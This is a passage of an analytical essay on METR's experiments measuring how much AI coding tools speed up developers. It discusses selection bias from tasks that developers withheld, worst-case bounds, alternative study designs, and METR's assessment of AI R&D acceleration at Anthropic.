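where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The forecast accounts for some tasks being harder than others, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. Over 246 completed tasks, β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

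METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| | Developers | Pay per hour | Time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second, returning developers | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second, new developers | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

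METR reports the last two results as speedups of −18% and −4%. The minus sign means less time, which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, calls the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% more time to 18% less.

The confidence interval for returning developers is consistent with no effect, but the change since the first experiment is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Newer tools are the obvious explanation, but the change could also come from six of the original developers not returning, if AI had slowed them down more than the other ten. METR has published both datasets, so anyone who can match the developers across them could check this by comparing the same ten people in each.

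### Selection before the coin toss

The coin toss makes the AI and no-AI tasks comparable, but only among the tasks that developers submit. In the second experiment, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Such tasks would have shown a 90% time saving, but they are missing from the data.

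METR had also cut the pay by two thirds, which probably made developers less willing to risk working without AI. Everyone in the second experiment got the lower rate, so METR can't use the data to separate the effect of pay from that of developers' growing enthusiasm for AI.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. One reason for doubt is that developers in the first experiment also expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. But their forecasts did indicate which tasks AI helped with most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown was largest where they forecast the smallest savings. METR's argument depends only on this ranking being right, so I think the estimates are more likely to understate the time saved than to overstate it, though I wouldn't call them a lower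 bound.

### Unfinished tasks and overlapping hours

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. But in the first experiment, developers left seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks unfinished after committing to complete them. If developers abandon the longest no-AI tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

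Abandoned tasks are easier to deal with than withheld ones, because METR knows which condition each abandoned task was in and how long the developer expected it to take. Suppose developers finish 95 of 100 AI tasks and 85 of 100 no-AI tasks, and that they could finish with AI any task they would finish without it. About ten of the 95 finished AI tasks are then ones that developers would have abandoned without AI. Removing the ten longest gives an upper bound on the time AI saves on tasks that developers would finish either way, and removing the ten shortest gives a lower bound.

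Timing was also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. Suppose a task takes 45 minutes without AI. With AI, the developer spends ten minutes on instructions and checking, and works on something else while the agent runs for 40 minutes. The task takes 11% longer from start to finish but 78% less of the developer's time. A log of when the developer and each agent were active would give both figures. Such a developer probably cares most about the time to finish a whole batch of tasks, but randomizing each task separately can't measure that if AI and no-AI tasks overlap.

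### What the withheld tasks could hide

Suppose developers withhold 30% of their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and that AI saves 4% on the rest. The overall saving is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × saving on withheld tasks

If AI saves no time on the withheld tasks, the overall saving is 2.8%. If it saves half the time, the overall saving is 17.8%, and if it saves 90%, as on the tasks that one developer described, it is 29.8%. The submitted tasks look the same in all three cases. Collecting ten times as many of them would make the 4% estimate for submitted tasks more precise but give no information about the 30% of tasks that were withheld. METR could recalculate GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under different rules because it had kept the disputed attempts, but it can't do the same here because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

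An evaluator can still calculate worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest overall savings compatible with the data. AI can't save more than 100% of the time spent on withheld tasks, so the upper bound is 2.8% + 30%, or 32.8%. There is no natural lower bound, because a task could take any amount of extra time. The overall saving could be negative even if developers may stop using AI whenever it slows them down, since developers in the first experiment could do that too and were slower on average. If AI at most doubles the time withheld tasks take, work takes at most 27.2% longer overall. If AI helps at least as much on withheld tasks as on submitted ones, the overall saving is between 4% and 32.8%.

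Calculating any of these bounds requires the share of work that developers withheld, but METR instead reports how many developers withheld tasks. To measure that share, METR could ask participants to list every task they work on, with a forecast for each, before they decide which to submit. It would also need to estimate the amount of work done by people who declined to take part. Including the sampling error in the 4% would widen the bounds further.

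With forecasts for the withheld tasks, the evaluator could also reweight the results by assuming that AI saves the same share of time on withheld and submitted tasks with similar forecasts. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried a rougher correction using METR's published data. AI reduced the time by 6% over all tasks, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest savings, which gave an overall reduction of 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and says that the method can't truly correct for selection.

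### Varying the pay

A selection model uses two equations, one for whether a developer submits a task and one for how much time AI saves on it. It links them through a correlation between the parts of each that the evaluator can't explain. If developers tend to withhold tasks with large savings, the model raises its estimate for the missing tasks. When the evaluator has only the submitted tasks, the size of this correction depends on assumptions, such as that savings follow a bell curve.

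The evaluator can rely less on those assumptions by varying something that affects whether developers submit tasks but not how much AI saves. Randomly assigned pay might work. Suppose developers on low pay submit 70% of their work and AI saves 4% on it, while developers on high pay submit 90% and AI saves 10%. If higher pay only adds tasks, the additional 20% of work must have an average saving of

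(0.9 × 10% − 0.7 × 4%) / 0.2 = 31%

The overall saving is then 9% plus a tenth of the unknown saving on the last 10% of work. If the unknown saving is between zero and 100%, the overall saving is between 9% and 19%, compared with 2.8% to 32.8% from the low-pay group alone.

This needs a large experiment. If each pay group had a standard error of 6 points, about what METR had for its new developers, the 31% would have a standard error of 34 points. METR's own pay cut can't replace random assignment, because the AI tools and the mix of projects changed at the same time.

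### Other ways to measure the speedup

One of METR's six suggestions for continuing the research is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that more developers accept random assignment for all their tasks. At $150 an hour, the first experiment's tasks cost about $74,000 in wages, and the second had more than three times as many tasks. Higher pay may not persuade someone who expects to lose 18 hours on a single task.

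METR could instead give every developer the same fixed tasks, so that no one could withhold any. But METR would have to write those tasks, and they might not represent developers' normal work, which could change the result considerably. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI, while their own participants were slower with AI on large projects they knew well.

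METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would have less opportunity to choose tasks based on whether AI was allowed, and METR could time whole batches of tasks. But more people would probably refuse to take part, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely. The comparison would also be less precise. With 14 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1 between one developer's tasks, the design effect is 2.3, so 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 350 independent ones.

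A better compromise might be to randomize tasks unevenly, which isn't among METR's six options. If developers had to give up AI for only 10% of their tasks, they would have less reason to withhold any. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of no-AI tasks, so METR would need about 2.8 times as many tasks to get the same precision as with an even split.

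The other three options don't require anyone to work without AI. Questionnaires are the cheapest. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey may have a selection problem of its own. The first experiment also showed that developers' estimates can be wrong by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a small staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

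Observational data cover work that developers would never submit to a coin toss, but turning them into a speedup takes strong assumptions. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

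increase in research output per person = 8^0.5 = 2.8

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 reduces the estimate to 2.1. Kwa thinks an increase of more than twofold is likely, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

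The last option is to test agents by themselves. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, and estimated horizons between zero and $3,300. Nobody has to work without AI in this test, but it covers only one project and relies on rough estimates of what people's improvements cost. It also doesn't measure how much faster a person works with an agent's help.

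### Evidence since February 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the original trial method unreliable, and METR does not appear to have published another randomised estimate since. It has instead looked directly at the pace of AI development at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews from an investigation that ran from August to October.

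METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considers that share very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in staff polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

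The assessment measures something closer to what METR wants to know than the developer experiments do, and developers couldn't bias it by withholding tasks from random assignment. But it has no control group, because METR can't observe how Anthropic would have progressed without AI over the same months. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it was. Outsiders can't easily test other explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
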